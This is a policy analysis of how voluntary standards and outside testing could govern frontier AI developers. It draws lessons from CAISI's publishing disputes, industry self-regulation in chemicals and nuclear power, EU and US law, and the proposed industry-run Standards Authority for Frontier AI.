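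Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (*CAISI Letter*, Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported a role for the National Security Agency in testing but argued that open results help other researchers. CAISI published two more reports in July, both on Chinese models, so the pause in publication was either short or incomplete.

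In his letter, Khanna asked the Commerce Department to explain the two departures, the deleted announcement and the reported block on publication. He also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. He wanted an answer by 1 September, but the department does not appear to have published one.

The government has also kept its wider testing arrangements secret. It finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for records and reached an agreement with the government. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials then declined to hand over key documents.

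In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

None of this shows that anyone changed a test result, and there can be good security reasons for withholding findings about cyberattacks. But a regular series of reports needs stable publication rules, and CAISI's appear to have changed within months. Britain's government could change UK AISI's rules too.

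### How an ISO programme could divide the powers

ISO's members come from all over the world, so no single government could order it to stop publishing, which is an advantage over CAISI. ISO's weakness would be its dependence on developers, but its rules could reduce this.

ISO could follow the Gujarat experiment by assigning accredited laboratories at random, paying them from a common fund and having other laboratories repeat some of the tests. Developers could pay into the fund according to their size, regardless of their results. ISO would also need a rule that developers may correct factual errors and point out security risks in a draft report but may not veto it. A separate panel could decide what to withhold, because a developer would be tempted to call an embarrassing result a security risk.

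ISO could not force a developer to grant access to its models, but it could publish the name of any company that refused and list the questions the refusal left unanswered. Brundage and colleagues go further, and would have auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Either response would put some pressure on a developer that cares about its reputation.

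## Voluntary adoption: when companies follow a standard and when they resist

A developer that cares about its reputation may still find a standard too expensive to follow. No law requires companies to follow a voluntary standard, but they may have little choice in practice. For example, Potoski and Prakash report in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* that Ford has required its suppliers to get certified to ISO 14001, ISO's standard for environmental management. A supplier that depended on Ford could not refuse without losing an important customer.

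### Five forms of resistance

A company that dislikes a standard can do more than ignore it.

| Form of resistance | What the company does | Closest AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to take part | Declines to sign, join or submit its product | Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025 |
| Weakening the text | Joins the committee and argues for softer requirements | No well-documented case |
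| Choosing a friendlier forum | Moves the work to a body where it has more influence | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google planned their own standards authority in 2026, without government oversight |
| Adopting in name only | Says it follows the standard but changes little | xAI's draft safety framework of February 2025 applied only to future models that were not yet in development |
| Lobbying against legal use | Accepts the practice as guidance but opposes a law that requires it | OpenAI opposed a California bill in 2024 that would have required safety plans and outside audits |

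These examples don't prove bad faith. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. The three companies may want an authority of their own because formal committees are slow. xAI published a fuller framework in August 2025, three months after its own deadline. OpenAI argued that frontier safety rules should be federal, and in June 2026 it proposed such rules in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

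Weakening a standard's text is the hardest form of resistance to document, because standards committees work largely in private. The oil industry has a clearer case. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, criticised the American Petroleum Institute for writing the industry's safety standards while also being its main lobbyist. Industry officials told the commission that these standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could easily reach. The US government had copied many of the standards into its regulations, so weak standards made the regulations weak too.

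The institute also spent years opposing a rule that would have required every operator to show it had a complete safety management system. The government announced such a rule only after the blowout. An AI standards authority run by companies that also lobby on AI law would have the same conflict of interest.

### Why companies follow plug standards more readily than safety standards

Suppose two companies make plugs and sockets. Each earns 10 if they use the same shape and 6 if they don't. A company that abandons the common shape loses 4, so nobody needs to check or punish it.

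A company that follows a safety standard bears the cost, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose two AI developers each earn 10 when neither follows a testing standard. Each developer that follows it spends 3 and makes a serious accident less likely. That reduction in risk is worth 2 to each of the two developers, because an accident would drive customers away from both. The public benefits too, but the companies don't earn anything from that.

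| | B follows | B doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows** | 11, 11 | 9, 12 |
| **A doesn't follow** | 12, 9 | 10, 10 |

If company B follows the standard, company A earns 11 by following it and 12 by not following it. If B doesn't follow it, A earns 9 by following it and 10 by not following it. A is better off not following in both cases, and so is B. In this prisoner's dilemma, they end up with 10 each, although both would earn 11 if both followed.

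A company that follows the standard gives up 3 and gets back 2, so outside pressure only has to be worth more than 1 to change its decision.

| Situation | Both follow | Only A follows | Neither follows | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside pressure | 11, 11 | 9, 12 | 10, 10 | Neither follows |
| Customers bring each follower 2 more | 13, 13 | 11, 12 | 10, 10 | Both follow |
| A stronger shared reputation makes each company's compliance worth 4 to both, not 2 | 15, 15 | 11, 14 | 10, 10 | Both follow |
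| A 50% chance of a law that costs each company 4, unless both follow | 11, 11 | 7, 10 | 8, 8 | Both follow or neither does |

A shared reputation gives companies the most reason to follow a standard when the industry is small. In the table, the lower risk of an accident is worth 8 to each company if both comply. If ten companies shared that risk equally, each company would gain only 0.8 from its own compliance, far less than the cost of 3.

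The threat of a law makes A's best choice depend on B's. If B follows the standard, A earns 11 by following and 10 by refusing, but if B refuses, A earns 7 by following and 8 by refusing. Each company therefore needs to trust the other to follow. The threat also has to be credible. If the chance of a law were only 20%, the expected loss would be 0.8, and a company could earn 11.2 instead of 11 by refusing while the other followed. A fine of 2 on any company that refused would work better, because each company would then earn more by following, whatever the other did.

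The government can also act as the customer. RAND, a research organisation, describes four ways to get developers to secure their models. One is a programme that authorises developers to supply the federal government. The others are government enforcement for high-risk developers, an industry consortium that certifies companies, and self-regulation with closer government help.

All this assumes that outsiders can tell whether a company follows the standard. Suppose a company can pretend to follow it at a cost of 0.5 without customers noticing. If the other company follows the standard, the pretender still gets the extra 2 from customers and the benefit of the other company's caution, so it earns 13.5 instead of the 13 it would earn by following. An audit makes pretending less profitable than following if it catches more than a quarter of pretenders and they then lose the extra 2.

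### Responsible Care: a programme without outside checks

The American chemical industry ran a large self-regulation programme called Responsible Care. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in October 1989 and required all its members to adopt it. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. King and Lenox describe the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

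Responsible Care had more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. A company that was required to keep reducing waste could do so by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the assessment. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any company for failing to meet the requirements.

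King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical release by its toxicity and compared each facility's total with the total expected for its size and type of production. Large and well-known companies were more likely to be members, and so were companies that polluted more than others in their sector. Members did not reduce their pollution faster than non-members. In two of the four main statistical models, members improved more slowly. In the other two, which controlled for lasting differences between companies or facilities, the difference was not significant.

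The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same period. Members' emissions fell too, but only non-members began cutting theirs faster after the programme started, so the members' decline alone is not good evidence that the programme worked. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public pressure at companies outside it.

The results look worse over a longer period. Among 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership of Responsible Care raised toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with similar plants whose owners had not joined. The estimate accounts for companies choosing whether to join, partly by using their membership of the association before Responsible Care existed. One possible explanation is that membership of the programme protected companies from criticism, so they had less reason to spend money on cutting pollution.

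### ISO 14001: a standard with outside audits

ISO 14001, published in 1996, also leaves companies to set many of their own targets. A company must review its environmental practices, assign responsibilities and plan how to correct problems, but it doesn't have to cut its pollution to a particular level. In the standard's early years, setting up the system and getting it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. An outside auditor checks each certified facility every year.

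Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities subject to clean air law, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. Over 2000 and 2001, certified facilities were out of compliance with the law 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. After adjusting for which facilities chose to get certified, Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification reduced the time out of compliance by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

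Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the adjustment. Facilities with middling compliance records were the most likely to join, and they would probably have done worse than average without the standard. The adjustment relies partly on the assumption that a facility's earlier emissions affected its later compliance only by affecting whether it joined. This may not hold, because a dirtier facility may be harder to keep within the law, but the result was much the same without the assumption.

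*Covenants with weak swords* (2005), another study by the same two researchers, found that facilities certified to ISO 14001 also reduced their emissions more than others did. The study covered more than 3,000 American facilities and is the closest comparison with Responsible Care, because both programmes dealt with management systems and researchers measured pollution under both. Results from other studies of ISO 14001 vary. *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (Potoski and Prakash, 2014) found that the standard's effect depended on how strict a country's own regulations were.

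ISO 14001 helped American facilities comply with laws that inspectors were already enforcing, and Potoski and Prakash don't claim that it would work as well with weaker laws. ISO/IEC 42001 also relies on outside audits, but frontier developers have fewer specific legal limits to comply with, so these audits may achieve less.

### INPO: the nuclear operators' institute

American electricity companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station. Every company with a nuclear plant had joined by the end of 1980. Membership is voluntary, but INPO can put heavy pressure on its members.

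INPO's teams visit each reactor about every two years, and chief executives hear the criticism in person, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. In its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay opening them until they had fixed safety problems. A company's rating also affects its insurance premiums. INPO twice showed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which ordered a shutdown in one case.

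GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found in 1991 that the NRC had access to INPO's evaluations but still carried out its own inspections.

According to slides about INPO on the website of CSIS, a Washington think tank, a typical plant went from seven automatic shutdowns a year in the 1980s to none 30 years after INPO was founded. An independent study, *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996), also found an improvement. It covered 5,349 periods of operation at 47 plants from 1976 to 1991, and the average period between shutdowns lengthened from 26 days before 1980 to 53 days after 1985. The risk of an unplanned shutdown fell mainly at plants that had been among the worst, while most of the others showed no significant change.

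It isn't clear how much of this improvement INPO caused. The NRC also increased its inspections and demanded better training after the accident. Because every company joined INPO, there were no non-members to compare them with.

Nuclear companies share a reputation to an unusual degree, since an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the oil spill commission's view that an industry's reputation may "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members". Even so, only one of nine start-ups in a US government reactor programme belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers in April 2026, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). One start-up said it was too early to commit because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors, and another hoped to join within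 the year. An AI programme could likewise fail to attract new companies, even if every established developer took part.

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on experience in aviation and nuclear power to argue that voluntary programmes can help make AI safer. The comparison with nuclear power is useful because both industries have few leading companies, and one company's disaster would hurt the others. But regulation protected American nuclear operators from much of the usual competition, so they lost less by sharing what they had learned or closing a plant for repairs. AI developers compete for the same customers, so a month's delay may cost them more.

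### Why the programmes had different results

| Programme | Outside checks | Consequences of doing badly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, up to 2001 | None required | Gentle pressure from other members | Members improved no faster, and may have polluted more |
| ISO 14001 | Annual audit of certified facilities | Few direct penalties | Better compliance and lower emissions in the American studies |
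| INPO | Expert visits about every two years | Higher insurance premiums, pressure from other chief executives, possible action by the NRC | Fewer unplanned shutdowns, though the NRC also did more |

Outside checks are the clearest difference between Responsible Care and the other two. ISO 14001 has weak penalties, so audits may help even when failing has few consequences. Managers and regulators told Potoski and Prakash that the audits discouraged companies from neglecting their commitments, but the study didn't test this directly. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King draws a similar conclusion from research on several programmes. The more effective ones often use outside checkers, and they rely on campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members.

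Trade associations find it hard to impose the penalties themselves. Competition law often limits how far companies can jointly punish another, and an association that depends on its members' fees has a reason not to expel them. King and Lenox therefore suggest leaving enforcement to outsiders who know enough to judge a company's performance. For AI, these could include accredited laboratories, insurers or a government institute.

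The evidence is weaker than that from a randomised experiment like the one on pollution auditors in Gujarat, because companies chose whether to join. Suppose a programme cuts its members' pollution by 10%, but the members start at 120 units each and other companies at 100. The members end at 108 and still look worse. If cleaner companies join instead, a useless programme could look successful. Researchers can compare similar companies and allow for their past records, but they may miss other causes, such as a new manager who seeks certification and also improves maintenance.

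### What AI developers have promised and done

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks explaining what level of risk from a model would be intolerable and what they would do to stay below it. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Four more companies joined later. The original deadline was the next major summit, in Paris in February 2025.

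In 2025 METR counted 12 companies that had published a safety framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mistral, IBM, Samsung and Zhipu had promised at the Seoul summit to publish one but were not on METR's list. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit, so the promise can have prompted at most nine of the 12. It probably influenced some of those nine, because several frameworks appeared in the days before the Paris summit.

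Publishing a framework is much easier than following one. Each company writes its own thresholds and can change them later, as chemical companies could with their targets under Responsible Care.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the early signatories of the EU's code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and said that other parts would harm innovation. Meta declined to sign, and none of the leading Chinese developers was an early signatory.

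Companies had a stronger reason to sign the code than to make the Seoul promise. The AI Act applies to a general-purpose model on the EU market whether or not its developer signs, and signing gives the developer a simpler way to show that it complies. A company therefore avoids less by refusing the code than by refusing a purely voluntary standard.

The British conference organiser Ditchley announced the latest set of promises, the Dumfries House Principles on AI, on 4 December 2026. The principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles held in Scotland in September. AsiaOne's *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped develop them.

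It isn't clear whether Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft have formally committed to the Dumfries House Principles on AI. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites a BBC report that all five were signatories. But the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes people from those companies only as participants who contributed to the text.

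The principles include "prudence at the frontier" and human accountability, and their aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". The announcement doesn't commit developers to any particular test, deadline or outside check. Without more detail, two people could disagree about whether a developer had been prudent and have no way to settle it. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said engineers now have to turn the principles into practice, for instance by deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, and by testing and monitoring systems as they change. A standards body could help with that work, but developers would still have to agree to outside checks.

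### When leading companies want a standard

Some companies may support a standard because it hurts their rivals. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses the opposite problem, free riding, in which companies leave others to pay for protecting the industry's reputation. Both problems can occur in the same industry, since smaller companies may avoid an expensive standard that the largest may welcome because the expense hurts smaller rivals.

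If a standard required an outside audit costing $500,000, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.005% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $5 million would spend 10%. The large developer could benefit if the cost forced the start-up out of the market. This worry led Aidan Gomez to accuse the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel".

Some requirements would also be harder for open-weight developers to meet. If a standard required companies to withdraw a model after finding a serious flaw, OpenAI could switch off access to a closed model, but Z.ai couldn't delete the copies of GLM-5.2 that people had already downloaded. Z.ai would have the same difficulty monitoring people who use those copies for misuse. A committee dominated by closed developers could describe either requirement as basic safety practice and use it to exclude open-weight models regardless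 of their capabilities.

However, users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so stricter rules for dangerous open-weight models may be justified even if they help closed developers. The committee could reduce the unfairness by limiting the harm a released model could help someone do, including after users had modified it, and letting developers choose how to meet that limit. An open-weight developer might remove dangerous material from the training data, while a closed one might rely on filters. Models with little dangerous ability could be exempt.

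The record so far doesn't show that leading companies support standards mainly to exclude rivals. Meta refused to sign the EU's code and Mistral, a much smaller company, signed it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the code mainly protected large companies. Meta's open-weight models may help explain its refusal, but Mistral also releases open-weight models. OpenAI's request for federal rules could reflect concern about safety, a wish to burden rivals, or both, so the details of a proposed rule are better evidence than the identity of the company asking for it.

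Publishing assessments without a pass mark would create less of a barrier than requiring a certificate. A small developer could still sell a model with a poor score or no score, unless its customers or a government insisted on a good one. If larger developers paid more into a common fund for testing, the cost would also be less likely to keep new companies out.

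## How a voluntary standard becomes an obligation

A standard can remain formally voluntary while a law, a contract or a court case creates serious consequences for companies that ignore it. These routes differ in who can enforce the standard and what a company loses by not following it.

### Citation in law

The strongest way to make a voluntary standard binding is a law that requires companies to follow it. American agencies usually cite one edition of a standard, and a newer edition has no legal force until the agency changes its rule. Although that delay does little harm with refrigerators, it could oblige developers of frontier models to keep running a test that every new model passes.

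US law also requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards where practical instead of writing their own. Under government policy, the bodies that write such standards should be open, balance different interests and hear appeals. ISO and IEC could probably meet these conditions, but an authority that three developers control might not.

The EU mostly uses a weaker form of citation. A law sets general requirements, and the European Commission asks a European standards body to work out the details. If the Commission accepts the result, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. Regulators must then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the presumption of conformity).

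Suppose a law requires adequate testing for hacking ability, and a harmonised standard describes how to do it. A developer that follows the standard only has to show its records, and a regulator who disagrees has to prove that the testing was inadequate. A developer that uses its own method has to persuade the regulator that the method is adequate. Both can comply, but the second takes a larger legal risk.

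Only standards that the Commission has requested and cited give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives no such presumption. An ISO text could give one if CEN and CENELEC adopted it and the Commission then cited it.

### General-purpose models under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

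These evaluations must follow standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but the Act doesn't contain any. An international test method could serve as one.

A provider can show compliance in one of three ways:

- It can follow a harmonised standard and get the presumption of conformity.
- Until such a standard exists, it can rely on the code of practice.
- It can use other adequate means, which the Commission then assesses.

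The code gives a developer less protection than a harmonised standard would, because following it doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the Act. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, and that it may take their commitments into account when setting fines. Developers that don't sign can expect more requests for information.

The code already requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory searched early and found nobody qualified. Only a few hundred people do this work full-time, so developers may often be able to use the second exception.

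The Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, either because a developer's documents aren't enough to judge compliance or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including source code. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

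UK AISI and CAISI test unreleased models only if the developers agree. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British law. The AI Office's power is much stronger, but the EU AI Act doesn't require it to test every model or publish its results. That power is better suited to investigations than to a regular series of public reports.

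### Two court rulings and the objection to private lawmaking

James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building, and repairs cost the builder more than €1.5 million. The builder sued Irish Asphalt, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice about a harmonised standard for such stone.

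In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that the standard was part of EU law, even though a private body had written it, because the Commission had requested, overseen and cited it. The court could therefore interpret it. But the court also ruled that the standard didn't decide the contract dispute. National judges could use other evidence of whether the stone was defective, and the presumption of conformity didn't oblige them to find that it was fit for sale. A developer that followed a harmonised AI standard could likewise satisfy the regulator and still lose a case against a customer.

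In the second case, two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused, partly to protect the standards bodies' copyright. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the refusal because people have an overriding interest in being able to read the law. The court did not decide whether harmonised standards can be copyrighted.

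Both rulings are relevant to the objection that private committees end up writing law. If the AI Act requires a bank's AI system to treat people fairly and an unelected standards committee chooses the measure of fairness, the committee has made a political decision.

Defenders of the system reply that the Commission writes the request and checks the result, and that governments and the European Parliament can object to a standard. Companies can also comply without following the standard. If the standards bodies refuse a request or deliver a text late, as they did with the standards for high-risk systems, the Commission can write common specifications that carry the same presumption. These are real controls, though the Commission may struggle to challenge a technical committee on a subject few Commission staff know well.

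The objection is much weaker for test methods than for pass marks. A committee can reasonably decide how laboratories should record a model's tools and token budget, but governments should decide how much help a model may give to a would-be bioterrorist.

### Purchasing, contracts and insurance

A government can require companies to meet a standard before they sell to it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) describes a version for the United States based on FedRAMP, the existing scheme for approving cloud services. A developer would choose a high, medium or low level of authorisation depending on how sensitive the work is, submit a security plan and have an outside assessor check it. The government could suspend or revoke the authorisation.

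If a standard is a condition of federal purchasing, the only penalty for not meeting it is the loss of federal business, so the pressure to comply depends on how much a developer sells to the government. If the requirements were too strict, some developers would choose not to seek federal contracts. The requirements also wouldn't cover a foreign developer that gives its models away.

Private contracts can also make a voluntary standard binding. A hospital could require its AI supplier to keep a certificate valid and to report serious incidents within three days. If the supplier failed to do either, the hospital could end the contract or claim damages. But a contract normally protects only the parties to it, so someone harmed by a cyberattack that used the same model would have no claim under it.

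An insurer can charge more, or refuse cover, if a developer doesn't follow a standard. It might also refuse to pay out if the developer falsely claimed to follow the standard. But to set a sensible price, the insurer needs to know how often accidents happen and what they cost, and there is little such data for frontier models. Most policies also cap payouts, so the insurer has no reason to care about losses above the cap.

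### The standard of care in negligence

Negligence law makes a company pay for harm that it caused by taking less care than a reasonable company would. American courts usually treat a standard as evidence of what reasonable care means. A company that followed the standard has a stronger defense, and the victim has a stronger claim if the company ignored it, but the court can still decide either way.

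In 1932 an American appeals court heard a case about two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios and so missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can fall behind what is reasonable. By the same reasoning, AI developers couldn't escape liability by agreeing on a lax standard.

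Hand later expressed the test as a formula. A company is careless if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose an outside test costs $500,000 and would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $2 billion loss. P × L is $2 million, so a developer that skipped the test would be careless. With frontier models, lawyers would spend most of their time arguing about P.

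Publishing assessments could affect these cases even without a pass mark. A developer would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm if it kept selling a model after a public report had described the model's weakness.

A standards body could face claims too. In 1996 New Jersey's highest court held the American Association of Blood Banks partly liable to a patient who had caught HIV from a transfusion. The association, which set standards for blood banks and inspected them, had not recommended a screening test that might have excluded the infected blood. An organisation that assessed frontier models would need insurance or legal protection against similar claims.

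Negligence law acts only after someone has suffered harm, and the victim has to show that the model caused it. It also can't make a company pay more than it owns, so it has less effect on the worst risks.

### Trade law

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade binds governments, not companies. When a government makes technical rules for products and a relevant international standard exists, it must base the rules on that standard unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's aim. Rules that follow the standard and serve a legitimate purpose, such as safety, are presumed not to obstruct trade unnecessarily.

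Peru used this rule to win a case in 2002 against the EU, which had reserved the name "sardines" for a European species. An international food standard allowed sellers to use the name for other species if they added a qualifier, as in "Pacific sardines".

In a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a group of countries hadn't produced an international standard, because other countries could join only by invitation. ISO and IEC, by contrast, are open to national bodies from every WTO member. A standard from a small network of government institutes, or from a few American companies, would probably not qualify as international.

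The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives ISO an advantage, but its effect on frontier AI may be small. The agreement covers goods, so it would apply to a car with AI in it, but probably not to an online chatbot, which looks more like a service. A government could also avoid using an ISO standard by arguing that an old test no longer works on new models. Only governments can bring a case, and since December 2019 the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals.

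### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning to create obligations among themselves. Their Standards Authority for Frontier AI grew out of a plan Demis Hassabis published on 14 July 2026. Hassabis wanted a federally supervised body whose board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter, and could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the risks became serious enough. He told Axios he hoped it would be running before the end of the year.

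According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) described growing support for the idea. But *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) notes that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against it.

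A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. 李 also says the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times.

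The reported tasks are to:

- support testing by outsiders before a model's release
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises
- certify outside auditors.

The working group has considered well-known people for the top positions, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and, as scientific adviser, METR's founder, Beth Barnes. It had not formally approached some of the people on its list. Some members want the authority to run tests itself because they doubt that the government's AI centre has enough resources. Meta and many open-weight developers would probably not be in the first round of assessments, though the authority's standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough.

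Critics doubt that the companies can police themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports Bill Gates's view that self-regulation is not enough and similar criticism from Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive. *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (IBTimes UK, 2026) points out that the plan leaves open who would regulate dangerous models. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told reporters that companies and politicians sometimes set up a new institution mainly to respond to public concern.

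The Council on Foreign Relations article raised two further objections to Hassabis's original plan, and both are stronger against a version without government supervision. An industry-funded body could lose public trust, as credit-rating agencies, which bond issuers pay, did in the 2008 financial crisis. Allied governments may also be unwilling to accept such a body, if it is American, as the judge of international standards.

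The latest reports, from late September, put the launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The authority's membership rules and enforcement powers were still undecided.

### FINRA's powers

The planned authority is modeled on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses the people who work for them and watches the markets for manipulation, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). FINRA gets its power from federal law and from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises it.

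| Power | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | Federal law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to join | No law requires a developer to join |
| Fines | Can fine firms and individuals | None reported |
| Expulsion | An expelled firm generally has to stop dealing with the public | An expelled developer could go on releasing models |
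| Approval of rules | The SEC must approve most rule changes | No government approval |
| Supervision | The SEC inspects FINRA, reviews its penalties and can remove its officers | No government supervision |
| Board | More public governors than industry ones | Undecided |

Compulsory membership makes the other powers effective. A broker that ignores a fine can lose its right to do business, but a developer that disliked a Standards Authority ruling could leave and keep its customers. The authority could still embarrass the developer, and insurers or large customers might insist on membership, but these pressures are much weaker.

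FINRA's board has a public majority, but that doesn't make it fully independent. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns of "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses sight of public priorities.

Supervision also protects FINRA legally. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't use a fast-track procedure to expel a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. The Constitution limits how far a private body can use government power without supervision by a public agency. If Congress gave the Standards Authority FINRA's powers, it would therefore also have to choose an agency to supervise the Authority.

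The slowdown that Hassabis mentions could also break competition law if competitors agree to delay products. Courts have exempted some conduct by securities self-regulators from competition law because the SEC supervises it, but a private AI authority could not make that argument.

### Laws that call for outside assessment

Some American states have moved faster than either the companies or Congress.

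| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it does about outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| New York's RAISE Act | Passed; takes effect in January 2027 | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed; takes effect in January 2027 | Annual audits from January 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill; revised version outlined in November | Annual audits by licensed auditors |
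| New Californian powers | Recommendations to the legislature | Independent monitors inside developers |
| Australia's six duties | Government plan; no date for a bill | Developers must permit independent evaluations |

The main duties in California's law apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they incorporate national and international standards. They can choose which standards to use, but they may face a penalty if they make a false statement about following them. The law therefore gives voluntary standards a little legal force without requiring anyone to adopt them.

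Illinois's law is very similar except for its audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). Developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The law also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion a year.

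Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from companies' own reports to independent verification. But a compliance audit doesn't have to measure what a model can do, and neither does an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. Auditors will need agreed criteria, which gives standards bodies a reason to finish some before 2028.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would take a similar approach nationally. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The duties it sets for a developer vary with the developer's size.

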